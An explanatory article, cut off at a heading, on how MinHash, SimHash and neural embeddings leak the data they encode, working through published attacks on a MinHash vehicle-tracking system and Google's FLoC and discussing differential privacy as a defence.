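# Do similarity-preserving embeddings of user data leak their content? The MinHash precedent and how to test model embeddings

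## Similarity sketches, embeddings and what counts as a leak

A similarity-preserving code is a list of numbers computed from a piece of data, such as a document, a photograph or a list of visited websites, so that similar data get similar codes. Search engines and databases use these codes because comparing two of them takes far less work than comparing two documents. The older codes, called sketches, come from fixed mathematical recipes such as MinHash and SimHash, while the newer ones, called embeddings, come from neural networks.

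Engineers first built sketches to save storage and computing time. Later, some organisations began to keep or share sketches in place of the data, assuming that nobody could recover the data from them. One proposal for traffic statistics stored MinHash sketches of vehicle movements, and Google's FLoC turned browsing histories into SimHash codes to sort people into advertising groups. Turati, Kubicek and colleagues (2023), in *Locality-Sensitive Hashing Does Not Guarantee Privacy!*, refuted the privacy claims of both. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, describe a similar common belief that embeddings are "privacy-preserving by construction" because they keep the meaning of a text and discard its wording.

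### MinHash, worked by hand

MinHash compares sets, so a document first has to become one. The usual way is to list every run of, say, four consecutive words. The example that Broder, in *On the resemblance and containment of documents* (1997), used was "a rose is a rose is a rose", which has only three distinct four-word runs. The Jaccard similarity of two sets $A$ and $B$ is the number of elements they share, divided by the number of elements that appear in at least one of them:

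$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The sets {1,4} and {1,3,4} share two elements out of three, so their Jaccard similarity is 2/3.

MinHash estimates this number without keeping the sets. It needs several hash functions, which are rules that turn each element into a number that looks random. The program applies one rule to every element of a set and keeps only the smallest result, then does the same with the next rule. The resulting list of smallest values is the MinHash signature. A toy case from Turati and colleagues has five possible elements and three rules, each of which takes the remainder after division by 5:

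| Element $x$ | $h_1 = x+3$ | $h_2 = 2x+1$ | $h_3 = 3x+4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

For the set {1,4}, the first rule gives 4 and 2, the second gives 3 and 4, and the third gives 2 and 1. Keeping the smaller value from each rule gives the signature (2,3,1). The same steps give {1,3,4} the signature (1,2,1). The two signatures agree in one of three places, so the estimated similarity is 1/3, while the true similarity is 2/3.

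The method still estimates the right quantity. Suppose a rule puts all the distinct elements of $A$ and $B$ into one random order, so that each is equally likely to come first. The two sets have the same minimum exactly when the first element belongs to both. So the chance of a match is the number of shared elements divided by the total number of distinct elements, which is the Jaccard similarity.

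Three rules are too few to measure a probability. With $n$ independent rules, the typical error is $\sqrt{J(1-J)/n}$. At a similarity of $J = 2/3$, that is about 0.27 for three rules and about 0.03 for 200. Broder thought 100 samples reasonable for practical use and 200 more than enough, and tested the approach by grouping over 30 million web pages from the AltaVista search engine into clusters of near-duplicates. According to the textbook chapter *Finding Similar Items*, a 1,000-byte signature can stand in for 200,000 bytes of set data and usually gives the similarity to within a few percent.

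Someone who knows the three rules can also recover the set behind the toy signature (2,3,1). In the first column, only element 4 produces a 2, so 4 must be in the set. Elements 2 and 3 would have produced something smaller, so they are absent. In the second column, only element 1 produces a 3, so 1 is in the set, and element 0 is absent because it would have produced a 1. The set is therefore {1,4}. The signature (1,2,1) reveals slightly less. It shows that 3 and 4 are in the set and that 0 and 2 are not, but 1 could be either. Any set that contains element 2 has the signature (0,0,0), which reveals nothing about the set's other elements. In real systems the range of possible elements is vastly larger and a signature points to at most a few hundred members of the set, but each value still rules out every element that would have hashed lower.

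### Locality-sensitive hashing and SimHash

MinHash belongs to a wider class, locality-sensitive hashing (LSH): families of hash functions under which similar inputs are likely to receive the same hash. Charikar (2002), in *Similarity Estimation Techniques from Rounding Algorithms*, gives a strict definition. For a function $h$ picked at random from the family, and any two objects $x$ and $y$,

$$\Pr[h(x) = h(y)] = \mathrm{sim}(x,y)$$

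where sim is a similarity score between 0 and 1. Charikar credits the idea to Piotr Indyk and Rajeev Motwani, whose own version asks for less: similar pairs must match with at least some fixed probability, and dissimilar pairs with at most some lower one.

Charikar also supplied a family for vectors, which are lists of numbers that one can picture as arrows from a common origin. Draw a random plane through the origin and write down 1 if the arrow lies on one side and 0 if it lies on the other. Repeat with fresh planes, and the string of bits is the SimHash. A plane gives two arrows different bits only if it passes between them, so for arrows at an angle $\theta$ the chance that a bit agrees is $1 - \theta/\pi$. The share of matching bits therefore estimates the angle, and with it the cosine similarity

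$$\cos\theta = \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|}$$

which is 1 when two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

For browsing histories, each website has its own fixed list of random numbers. The browser adds up the lists for all the sites in a history and keeps only the signs of the totals. In a five-bit example from Turati and colleagues, one history contains Google, YouTube and Facebook, and the other has Netflix in place of Facebook. Their codes, 10011 and 10111, agree in four of five places (80%), which happens to be close to the roughly 73% that the theory predicts.

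### Embeddings and how encoders learn them

An encoder, the neural network that computes embeddings, learns which inputs to place near one another from examples of matching pairs, such as a question and a passage that answers it, rather than from a fixed formula. The standard method is contrastive training. Each step processes a batch of matching pairs and adjusts the encoder's internal settings to raise the similarity within each pair and lower the similarity between items from different pairs. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) explains that the other $B-1$ documents in a batch of size $B$ serve as wrong answers, so none have to be supplied separately, and that larger batches generally work better. *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?* (2026) reports that training CLIP-type encoders, which match images with captions, can take batches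 of 32,768 pairs.

The quantity that training tries to make small is a loss. The text encoders in *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) use a common form, which for a single query is:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{e^{a/\tau}}{e^{a/\tau} + e^{b_1/\tau} + \dots + e^{b_m/\tau}}$$

Here $a$ is the cosine similarity between the query and its right answer, $b_1$ to $b_m$ are its similarities to the $m$ wrong answers, and $\tau$ is a small constant that sharpens differences. The loss for a batch is the average over its queries. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.05 and there is one wrong answer. If the right answer scores 0.80 and the wrong one 0.60, the fraction is 0.98 and the loss is about 0.02. If the wrong one scores 0.78, the fraction drops to 0.60 and the loss rises to about 0.51, so training pushes the encoder strongly to separate the two.

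This formula neither rewards nor penalises the encoder for keeping names, numbers or exact wording. But developers tend to train on hard negatives, which are wrong answers that closely resemble the right one. For example, *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) selected the page images most similar to each query and dropped only those whose similarity exceeded 95% of the right answer's. To rank a passage above a nearly identical one, an encoder must register some detail that distinguishes them, so training on hard negatives probably makes embeddings retain more of the original.

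Embeddings also have plenty of room to store a text's content, while a sketch is normally much smaller than its document. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, one of the encoders that Elaasar and Lopes studied, produces 1,536 numbers for a text of any length. At the usual four bytes per number, the embedding of a 70-character sentence is nearly 90 times the size of the sentence.

### The contrast with cryptographic hashes

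The word "hash" causes some confusion here, because the best-known hash functions have the opposite purpose. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 should give two nearly identical files codes with no visible relation. It should also have pre-image resistance, which means that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output. Locality-sensitive hashes usually lack this property, and Turati and colleagues argue that some leakage is unavoidable, because a code that can be used to measure how similar two objects are must carry information about each of them. The size of the code limits how much information it can hold, and longer codes are both more useful and more revealing.

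Organisations do not always distinguish cryptographic hashes from similarity-preserving ones. In *How we use Technology to detect harmful content*, Microsoft says that it checks photos and videos on its consumer services against known illegal material using PhotoDNA and MD5, and that nobody can recreate the original images from the hashes. MD5 is an old cryptographic hash that finds exact copies, while PhotoDNA preserves similarity, so a resized or slightly altered copy still matches. Microsoft's PhotoDNA page also says that a PhotoDNA hash "is not reversible". The programmer Anish Athalye responded in *Inverting PhotoDNA* with a machine-learning program that recovers rough body shapes and faces from PhotoDNA hashes. These are far from the original photographs, but most people would not expect a hash described as "not reversible" to reveal them.

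Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, makes a more careful claim about embeddings. According to its security page, its servers split a customer's files into chunks, compute an embedding of each and store the embeddings with Turbopuffer, an outside database company. For customers in privacy mode, the servers store no readable code. When a search finds a relevant embedding, the editor fetches the matching lines from the customer's own machine. In its list of suppliers, Cursor describes the data Turbopuffer holds as "obfuscated code data". But Cursor acknowledges that researchers have reversed embeddings in some cases. It considers an attack on its own system fairly difficult because existing attacks depend on access to the encoder and on short texts. It concedes that an intruder in the database could still learn something about the code.

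### Kinds of leak

In inversion, the most obvious kind of leak, an attacker reconstructs all or part of the input from its code. Attribute inference targets one fact, such as a diagnosis, and need not reconstruct anything. Success at one does not imply success at the other. Elaasar and Lopes caution that the score they use for overall resemblance between a reconstructed text and its original does not measure whether names, figures or personal attributes were recovered. A reconstruction might capture the gist of a medical question but get the drug wrong, and a simple classifier might still identify the illness from the same embedding.

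Linkage means showing that two codes, or a code and a named record, belong to the same person, and it requires no knowledge of the content. If one person's data produce similar codes in two databases, and one database includes names, the match is enough to identify the person in the other.

In guess confirmation, the attacker encodes a guessed input and checks whether the result matches the stored code. This works even against cryptographic hashes when there are few possible inputs. Turati and colleagues point out that one could hash the identifiers of every mobile user in advance and look up the matches. Similarity-preserving codes make the problem worse, because a nearly correct guess produces a code close to the stored one. The attacker can therefore tell whether each change brings the guess closer, and improve it step by step.

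A correct guess is not always evidence of a leak, since anyone could guess that a doctor's note contains the word "patient". A fair test compares the attacker's score with the prior-only baseline, the score an attacker reaches from general knowledge of such data without any information from the target's code. Only the improvement over that baseline counts as a leak.

### What the attacker has

How bad a leak is depends on the attacker's position, and three questions describe most of it:

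- What does the attacker hold? It might be a single code, a whole stolen database, or codes together with labels such as file names and dates.
- Does the attacker know which function produced the codes?
- Can the attacker submit inputs to that function and see the results? This is query access.

Elaasar and Lopes assume an attacker who has obtained embeddings and knows which encoder made them. The attacker can run any text through the encoder but cannot see its inner workings or the source texts. This seems realistic for a database theft, since anyone can buy access to a commercial encoder. With MinHash, anyone who knows the formulas can compute them, so knowing the function and being able to run it amount to the same thing. But with a neural encoder, a person may query a commercial model without seeing its internals, or may hold stolen embeddings without knowing which model produced them.

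How much a MinHash comparison leaks can depend heavily on whether the hash functions are secret. In *On the Privacy of Sublinear-Communication Jaccard Index Estimation via Min-hash*, Liang, Choi and colleagues examined the "folklore belief" that MinHash protects its inputs. They considered two parties who compare their sets and learn only how many positions in their signatures match. Suppose an attacker knows everything in both sets except whether one element is present. If the hash functions are public, the attacker can rerun the computation with and without that element and check which result matches the observed count. If the functions are secret, the attacker can't do this. But keeping them secret would require computing the hashes under encryption, which Liang and colleagues doubt people will do in practice.

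### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a formal guarantee against this sort of attacker. It applies to a randomised procedure $A$ that takes a database and produces an output. The procedure is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every two databases $D_1$ and $D_2$ that differ in one person's data, and for every possible output $O$,

$$P[A(D_1) = O] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot P[A(D_2) = O]$$

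When $\varepsilon$ is 0, the output has the same probabilities whether or not the person is in the database, so it reveals nothing about them. When $\varepsilon$ is 1, the person's presence can make any given output at most about 2.7 times as likely. A looser version, $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy, allows the bound to fail by a tiny amount $\delta$. The guarantee holds however much the attacker already knows about everybody else.

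A procedure with no randomness cannot meet this definition unless its output is the same for every input. With the three public rules above, the set {1,3,4} produces the signature (1,2,1) with probability 1, and {1,4} produces it with probability 0, so no value of $\varepsilon$ can bound the first probability by a multiple of the second. The randomness must also be hidden from the attacker. Liang and colleagues add random noise to the count of matches, which gives the $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ guarantee. They also prove that secret hash functions suffice without noise if the overlap makes up a constant fraction of both sets. For public functions without noise, they can prove only a weaker property, which holds only if the attacker is sufficiently uncertain about the other party's set. The designers of the MinHash system for vehicle movements used public functions and no noise, but still claimed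 that it was differentially private.

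## MinHash sketches of vehicle movements

City planners want to know which routes carry the most traffic. The simplest way to find out is to record where every vehicle goes, but such records are easy to trace back to people, even without names. Gao (2017), in *Don’t Collect Too Much*, cites research in which four points in space and time were enough to single out 95% of 1.5 million users. Gao proposed collecting less data. In *MinHash Hierarchy for Privacy Preserving Trajectory Sensing and Query*, Ding, Ni and colleagues (2017), including Gao, designed a system in which roadside checkpoints never store a list of vehicles, only a MinHash signature of it.

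The team's privacy claims for this design varied in strength. In their abstract, Ding and colleagues described "a model inspired by the differential privacy model", while Gao's slides described the signatures as "differentially private for dense traffic". According to Turati and colleagues, the paper itself states differential privacy as a theorem.

### How the checkpoints estimate traffic

A checkpoint is a Wi-Fi access point or cell tower that detects nearby vehicles and phones. Its signature starts with infinity in every position. When a vehicle passes, the checkpoint applies each hash function to the vehicle's identifier and replaces the value stored for that function if the new hash is smaller. It keeps nothing else about the vehicle. The signature is therefore always the MinHash of the vehicles that have passed so far.

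Traffic estimates are possible because all checkpoints use the same hash functions. On a route through checkpoints A, B and C, the three signatures agree in a given position only if, among all the vehicles that passed at least one of the checkpoints, the one with the smallest hash passed all three. The share of positions where all three signatures agree therefore estimates the share of those vehicles that passed all three checkpoints. To answer queries quickly, Ding and colleagues arranged progressively smaller samples of the checkpoints in layers, so query time grows only logarithmically with the number of checkpoints.

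The estimate works because a vehicle produces the same numbers wherever it goes. Even someone who doesn't know the hash functions can therefore infer that a value stored at A, B and C almost certainly came from one vehicle that passed all three. This links the vehicle's visits to those places, but doesn't by itself reveal whose vehicle it was.

### Working out where a vehicle went

Turati and colleagues assumed an attacker who can read the checkpoints' signatures and knows the hash functions. To follow a particular vehicle, the attacker also needs its identifier. The attacker hashes the identifier with every function and compares the results with each checkpoint's signature, position by position:

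- If the vehicle's hash is lower than the stored minimum in any position, the vehicle cannot have passed, because its hash would have replaced that minimum.
- If it is never lower and is equal in at least one position, the vehicle almost certainly passed. The only other explanation is that a different vehicle happened to have the same hash.
- If it is higher in every position, the matter is open. Other vehicles set all the minimums, and this one may or may not have been among the rest.

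In their example there are two hash functions, and the vehicle's hashes are (9,11).

| Checkpoint | Signature | First position | Second position | Did the vehicle pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (8,12) | 9 is higher than 8 | 11 is lower than 12 | No |
| 2 | (6,3) | 9 is higher than 6 | 11 is higher than 3 | Open |
| 3 | (2,7) | 9 is higher than 2 | 11 is higher than 7 | Open |
| 4 | (4,11) | 9 is higher than 4 | 11 equals 11 | Almost certainly |
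| 5 | (11,5) | 9 is lower than 11 | 11 is higher than 5 | No |

For checkpoint 1, the first position in the sketch is consistent with a visit, but the second rules it out. Each extra hash function therefore gives the attacker another chance to determine whether the vehicle visited a checkpoint.

An attacker can also start from a place and infer who was there. Suppose the attacker wants to know which of five vehicles passed checkpoint 4, and their hashes are (9,11), (2,8), (12,13), (7,10) and (5,18). The second and fourth cannot have passed, because 2 is lower than the checkpoint's first minimum, 4, and 10 is lower than its second, 11. The first almost certainly passed, because its second hash equals the checkpoint's second minimum. The other two remain possible.

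How often the attacker gets a definite answer depends on how busy the checkpoint is. Suppose $n$ vehicles passed and the hashes behave like random numbers. Each of the $n$ is equally likely to hold a given minimum, so with 200 functions the chance that a particular visitor holds at least one is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{n}\right)^{200}$$

A vehicle that did not pass hashes below a given minimum with probability $1/(n+1)$, so the attacker can rule it out with probability $1 - \left(\frac{n}{n+1}\right)^{200}$. The two come out almost the same:

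| Vehicles that passed | Chance of confirming a visitor | Chance of ruling out a non-visitor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 87% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 18% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 2% |

On a quiet road, the signature reveals about as much as the list of vehicles it replaced. At a busy checkpoint it hides most vehicles, but when 10,000 pass, it still reveals the presence of about 198 of them, or 2%.

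### The taxi test in Porto

The data Ding and colleagues used were not public, so Turati and colleagues tested the attack on taxi journeys in Porto, Portugal. They took 30,000 journeys, treated each as a separate vehicle, and laid an 88 by 88 grid of checkpoints over the area, 7,744 in all. Each checkpoint used 200 hash functions. They ran the attack on every vehicle and repeated the experiment five times with new sets of journeys.

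A journey passed about 26 checkpoints on average. The attack narrowed these to an average of 805 possible checkpoints, or about 10% of the map, which in Porto is roughly a neighbourhood. The standard deviation between vehicles was large, at 440 checkpoints. For one journey of 27 checkpoints, the attack left only two possible routes. Another journey, of 28 checkpoints, was hidden among 2,018 candidates, but 16 checkpoints held a value equal to one of the vehicle's own hashes, so the attacker could place the vehicle at those 16.

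The 10% figure fits the formulas above. If the journeys were spread evenly, about 100 vehicles would pass each checkpoint, and the attacker would fail to rule out about 14% of the places where a given vehicle had not been. But the figure probably overstates the leak, because the checkpoints the attacker cannot rule out are mostly the busy ones, and anyone who knows Porto could guess that a taxi spent its time in the busy parts of town. Turati and colleagues do not report a prior-only baseline, such as how much of a typical route lies within the busiest 10% of checkpoints. The exact matches are much stronger evidence, because no one could infer from general knowledge of taxi traffic that a particular taxi passed 16 specific places.

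In other respects, the test favored the system. Turati and colleagues had to discard points at the edges of the map, where traffic is thin and the attack works best. They also did not use timing or common commuting patterns to narrow down the open checkpoints, though a real attacker could.

### Why stronger hashes do not help

The system's recommended hash functions have the form $h(x) = ax + b \bmod p$, where $p$ is a prime number larger than the number of vehicles. Such a function gives every vehicle a different hash, and anyone can invert it. For example, suppose $h(x) = 7x + 3 \bmod 101$ and a checkpoint has stored the minimum 2. The only vehicle with that hash is 72, since $7 \times 72 + 3 = 507 = 5 \times 101 + 2$. The attacker can therefore identify vehicle 72 from the stored number without first suspecting it.

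The design allows for a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which nobody can run backwards, but the list of vehicles is short enough that an attacker can still build a table of every identifier's hashes in advance. For a million vehicles and 200 hash functions, the table needs 200 million hashes, which takes a little over three minutes at a million hashes per second, a rate an ordinary laptop can manage. To follow a single known vehicle, the attacker needs only 200 hashes.

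A longer hash does not help either, because it makes accidental collisions rarer, so an exact match is stronger evidence that the vehicle was there.

Mixing a secret key into the hash, as in tabulation MinHash, a method for linking records about people, would stop an outsider from building the table. But every checkpoint in a traffic system would need the same key for the signatures to be comparable, so a thief who extracted it from one checkpoint could attack them all. The operator would have the key and could still build the table. Even with a key, the same value would appear at every checkpoint where a particular vehicle had the minimum hash value.

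### The refuted privacy claim

Turati and colleagues refuted the claim of differential privacy with a case that needs only one hash function and one checkpoint. Let $D_1$ be a set of vehicles, and let $D_2$ be the same set without vehicle $t$, which happens to have the lowest hash. With $D_1$, the checkpoint always stores $h(t)$. With $D_2$, it always stores something larger. For the output $h(t)$, the definition would therefore require

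$$1 \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot 0$$

which is false for every $\varepsilon$. The looser $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ version doesn't rescue the claim, because $\delta$ would have to be 1, and a guarantee that may fail with probability 1 guarantees nothing.

Gao's condition of dense traffic has a basis: if 10,000 vehicles pass, the chance that a given one holds a given minimum is only 1 in 10,000. But that probability is an average over all the hash functions the system might have used. Once the system has fixed its functions and the attacker knows them, the attacker can work out which vehicle holds each minimum. Dense traffic reduces the share of visitors the system exposes, but it does not protect those it does expose.

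### When a MinHash comparison is private

A checkpoint publishes its whole signature, but many uses of MinHash reveal much less. For example, two hospitals comparing their patient lists might learn only how many positions of their signatures match. Liang and colleagues studied this setting, and because of how they reach their results, none apply to the vehicle system.

The amount of noise needed depends on how much one person can change the count. Adding an element to a set changes a position in the set's signature only if the element hashes below everything already in the set. For a set of $n$ elements, this happens with probability at most $1/(n+1)$ in each position. With a million elements and 500 hash functions, the extra element usually changes nothing, and the chance that it changes four or more positions is about $3 \times 10^{-15}$. Noise that hides a change of four is therefore enough.

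Liang and colleagues use Laplace noise, random numbers that are usually close to zero. In this example, at $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise shifts the count by about four on average, which changes the estimated similarity by 0.008. The ordinary error of MinHash with 500 functions is larger, about 0.022 when the true similarity is one half. Neither side is allowed to see the exact count, so each adds dummy entries to its list, and a cryptographic protocol then counts the entries the two lists share. The protocol uses 592 bits per entry, or about 37 kilobytes for 500 functions, plus the dummy entries.

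Without noise, secret hash functions can still protect people, because the count of matching positions is random. Each position matches with a probability equal to the Jaccard similarity, so the count varies like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, which hides the effect of one person. The protection fails if the two sets have nothing in common, because the count is then always 0 and a count of 1 would show that someone belongs to both. This is why the theorem requires the overlap to be a constant fraction of both sets.

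With public functions, an attacker who knows the rest of the data can recompute the count, so chance no longer hides anyone. Liang and colleagues therefore turn to distributional differential privacy, which counts the attacker's uncertainty about the rest of the data as a source of randomness. They prove it under either of two conditions on the elements that only the other party has:

- Each element is very hard to guess by itself. The theorem measures this in bits and requires as many as the security parameter, which cryptographers often set at 128. An element picked at random from a list of a million has only about 20.
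- The set as a whole is hard to guess, although single elements may be easier. The range of possible elements must then grow at least as fast as the fourth power of the number of unshared ones. For 1,000 unshared elements, that suggests something like a trillion possibilities.

The second result is asymptotic, so the trillion is only a rough guide, but probably no register of vehicles comes near it. MinHash has the same weakness here as cryptographic hashing, because the list of vehicles is short enough to enumerate, which leaves the attacker with too little uncertainty. The results are better when elements are hard to guess. For sets of a million such elements and at least 500 functions, Liang and colleagues calculated values of $\varepsilon$ between 0.5 and 5.

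All of these theorems concern the released count of matches, which is a single number between 0 and 200 if there are 200 hash functions. They don't cover the raw signature, which consists of 200 separate minimums, each the hash of an actual vehicle. They therefore can't be used to defend a system that stores or shares signatures. Adding hash functions makes a noiseless count more private because it increases the random variation, but it makes a raw signature less private because it gives an attacker more values to check guesses against.

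### Adding noise to the signature

A system that must share signatures could add noise to them. *Differentially Private Sketches for Jaccard Similarity Estimation* (Aumüller, Bourgeat and Schmurr, 2020) gives two ways for users to do this on their own devices before sending anything, so they don't have to trust the recipient. The better one, RRMinHash, uses a second hash to shrink each minimum to a single bit, then flips each bit with some probability. To estimate similarity, the recipient counts the matching bits in two codes and corrects for matches that arise by chance.

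The flipping probability depends on how many bits one item could affect. The guarantee here covers adding or removing one item, such as a film in a user's history or a vehicle at a checkpoint. In a set of 500 items, one item rarely changes more than one of the 20 bits, so at $\varepsilon = 4$ each bit needs to flip only 1.8% of the time. In a set of 50 items, one item could plausibly change three bits, and the flipping probability rises to 21%.

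So the method works only for large sets. Aumüller and colleagues measured the average error in the estimated similarity at $\varepsilon = 4$, for pairs of sets with a true similarity of 0.5. It was about 0.35 for sets of 50 items, 0.15 for 500 and 0.05 for 2,000. Similarity ranges from 0 to 1, so an estimate with an error of 0.35 is close to useless. The privacy guarantee at $\varepsilon = 4$ is already weak, since it lets one item make an output up to 55 times as likely.

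They also tried to find each user's nearest neighbour in real data. Among people who had each rated at least 500 films highly, one-bit MinHash without noise placed the true nearest neighbour in its top ten 58% of the time, compared with 19% for RRMinHash at $\varepsilon = 4$ and 31% at $\varepsilon = 8$. The top-hundred figures, 99% without noise and 91% with it at $\varepsilon = 4$, are less informative because the group had only 124 people, so a random ordering would reach about 81%. Among music listeners with about 20 favourite artists each, the top-ten figure fell from 42% to 4%.

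Noise suits traffic data poorly. It would barely affect the estimates at busy checkpoints, where the attack is weakest, but would ruin them on quiet roads, where the attack identifies nearly everyone.

For sets of a million items, Liang and colleagues found that their noisy count was more accurate than RRMinHash for the same amount of communication. But both parties must take part in a protocol for every comparison, whereas an RRMinHash user can publish a noisy signature once and let others compare it with any number of signatures later.

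Some schemes have also claimed more privacy than they provide. In *PrivMin* (2017), a trusted cloud service holds both users' sets and releases a noisy version of their similarity. For each position of a signature, the service randomly either keeps the true minimum or replaces it with a random value that is probably close to it. Liang and colleagues judge that the scheme uses its noise mechanism correctly but adds too much noise.

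A more basic problem seems to be that about half the positions escape the noise and keep their exact minimum. The proof in *PrivMin* includes the privacy loss from the random choices and the noisy positions, but not from the exact ones. Suppose the noise picks almost evenly among 30,000 possible values, and a vehicle has the lowest hash at some position. Its value then appears there about 30,000 times as often when the vehicle is in the set as when it isn't. That corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ above 10, while the scheme's tests used values of 1 or less. Releasing only the similarity hides most of this difference, but the claimed guarantee does not hold for the signature.

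A successor by Yan and colleagues picks each reported value at random from the hashes of the user's own items. Aumüller and colleagues showed that this scheme is not differentially private either, for the same reason as the checkpoints. A value can appear only if the user has the corresponding item. With the recommended settings and an $\varepsilon$ of 1.2 or more, the scheme always picks the smallest hash, which is plain MinHash with no noise.

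### Many checkpoints, one vehicle

Turati and colleagues object to using *PrivMin* or a similar scheme, PrivRec, at each checkpoint separately. Even a sound scheme would protect only one signature at a time, and a vehicle contributes to many. Someone would still have to show that the guarantee holds when an analyst combines signatures from many checkpoints. Under the standard rule for combining differentially private outputs, the values of $\varepsilon$ add up. A vehicle that passes 26 checkpoints, each with $\varepsilon = 1$, has a total of 26, and $e^{26}$ is nearly 200 billion. The true privacy loss could be smaller, but nobody has proved that for this system.

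The hierarchy also needs to merge signatures, so that an analyst can treat several checkpoints as one. To merge two MinHash signatures, one keeps the smaller value in each position, and counting a vehicle twice changes nothing. In the thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, Desfontaines proved that this convenience limits privacy. The proof concerns sketches that estimate the number of distinct people in a group, that analysts can merge, and that do not change when the same person is added again. MinHash signatures can also be used to estimate this number.

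An attacker can test such a sketch by adding the target to it. If the sketch changes, the target was certainly not in it. If it stays the same, the target is more likely to have been there. Turati and colleagues used this comparison to rule out checkpoints. For a sketch to be private, adding most people would have to leave it unchanged, so that an unchanged sketch reveals little, but such a sketch cannot count people accurately. Desfontaines showed that the error of a private sketch must grow exponentially with the number of people. Even if the privacy requirement applies only to groups above 500, the error becomes unreasonably large after about 20,000 people. This limit applies to both randomised and deterministic sketches.

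RRMinHash avoids this limit because nobody can merge its noisy bits in this way. That suits users who each publish one finished code, but not the vehicle system, where checkpoints update their signatures all day and analysts combine them afterwards.

Later research has tried other ways to compare records or journeys privately, but it has not repaired the vehicle system. *Locality Sensitive Hashing of Trajectories Under Local Differential Privacy* (Boninsegna, 2023) cites the attack and examines a different design, in which each traveller hashes their own journey and randomises the result. One such hash records which cells of a grid the journey touches. A grid of 10 by 10 cells gives $2^{100}$ possible hashes, and the $\varepsilon$ needed for useful results grows with the natural logarithm of that number, which is about 69. An $\varepsilon$ of that size gives almost no privacy, and Boninsegna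 did not go on to run experiments.

Another approach is to hide the signatures with cryptography. *xDup* (2026), a system that helps humanitarian organisations find people who have registered twice, describes an earlier method that groups MinHash values into fingerprints, so that similar records are likely to share at least one. Two parties compare their fingerprints using private set intersection, a protocol that reveals only the entries their lists have in common. In a test that matched one record against a database of 131,072, the method was less accurate than the exact Jaccard similarity, and *xDup* uses its own encoding instead.

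## Google's FLoC and the hashing of browsing histories

Google's FLoC gave websites one cohort number per person, far less than the 200 hash values stored by each vehicle checkpoint. In *Intent to Experiment*, the Chrome engineer Xiao (2021) described the cohort number as a label "shared by thousands of people" with similar browsing habits.

Google wanted FLoC to replace third-party cookies. These cookies let a company whose adverts or tracking code appear on many websites follow one person across those sites, by storing an identifier in the person's browser and reading it back on each site. *Privacy Limitations of Interest-based Advertising on The Web* (Berke and Calacci, 2022) reports that the average advertising revenue of the top 500 publishers fell by 52% when Google switched the cookies off in a 2019 experiment. With FLoC, advertisers would learn what a group of people liked without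 seeing anyone's browsing history.

### From a week of browsing to a cohort number

Google tested FLoC from March to July 2021 on 0.5% of eligible Chrome users in ten countries. *FLoC Origin Trial & Clustering*, a page by Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, describes the version in the trial. The browser took only the domain names, not the individual pages, from the person's last seven days of browsing. It counted a domain only if one of its pages requested the cohort number or loaded adverts. It then computed a 50-bit SimHash from the lists of random numbers assigned to the remaining domains.

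A Google server grouped the hashes by their first bit, then kept splitting each group on the next bit as long as both halves had at least 2,000 people. Turati and colleagues illustrate this with eight people and a minimum group size of two. The hashes are 00011, 01101, 10000, 10011, 10110, 10111, 11001 and 11110. The two that start with 0 stay together because splitting them would leave one person in each half. The other six split into four that start with 10 and two that start with 11. The four split again, so the final cohorts are 0, 100, 101 and 11.

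In the trial, this procedure produced 33,872 cohorts, each defined by the first 13 to 20 bits of the hash. Each cohort had at least 2,000 people, so the grouping must have drawn on at least about 68 million people. The server sent the list of cohorts to every browser, and each browser looked up its own cohort number.

The minimum size gives k-anonymity, meaning the released data cannot distinguish a person from at least $k-1$ others. For further protection, Chrome withheld the number from people who had visited fewer than seven domains that week, and it dropped 792 cohorts whose members visited sensitive sites, such as medical or religious ones, much more often than the general population.

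### Finding a history that fits a hash

Turati and colleagues assumed an attacker who runs a website or a tracking service. Chrome's code is open, so the attacker can compute hashes, and the target's browser sends the attacker its cohort number. They also assumed that the attacker can add fake users to the system and buy a sample of real browsing histories.

The first of their three attacks finds a history with a given hash. It starts from a list of candidate sites and looks for the largest part of the list that gives the right signs. Let $x_i$ be 1 if the attacker keeps site $i$ and 0 otherwise. Let $\eta_{ij}$ be the $j$-th random number of site $i$, and let $s_j$ be 1 if the $j$-th bit of the target hash is 1, and $-1$ if it is 0. The problem is then:

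$$\text{maximise } \sum_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_j \sum_i \eta_{ij}\,x_i \ge 0 \ \text{ for every bit } j$$

This is an integer program, for which good general-purpose solvers exist. Asking for the largest list prevents the solver from returning an empty one, which would satisfy every condition.

In the earlier example, Google, YouTube and Netflix have the hash 10111. Suppose the attacker starts with Google, YouTube and Facebook, whose totals are 0.59, −1.64, −1.14, 0.76 and 1.84. The third total has the wrong sign. Removing Facebook changes the totals to 0.52, −1.61, 0.41, 1.38 and 0.23, which give 10111. The attacker now has a history with the right hash and two of the three true sites, but no evidence that the user visited Netflix.

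Turati and colleagues tried this on lists of up to 32 items, with hashes of different lengths:

| Bits in the hash | Lists with a matching part | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 0.5 seconds |
| 10 | 95% | 2.0 seconds |
| 15 | 64% | 5.0 seconds |
| 20 | 34% | 5.9 seconds |
| 25 | 11% | 12.8 seconds |

Longer hashes are harder to match because each extra bit rules out about half of the remaining possibilities. But FLoC never used more than 20 bits, and an attacker whose list fails can try another. At 20 bits, each match should take about 17 seconds to find.

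So SimHash has no pre-image resistance at these lengths. But a history that matches the hash is usually not the true one. A list of 27 items has about 134 million subsets, and on average about 4,000 of them match any given 15-bit hash.

### Splitting a cohort with fake users

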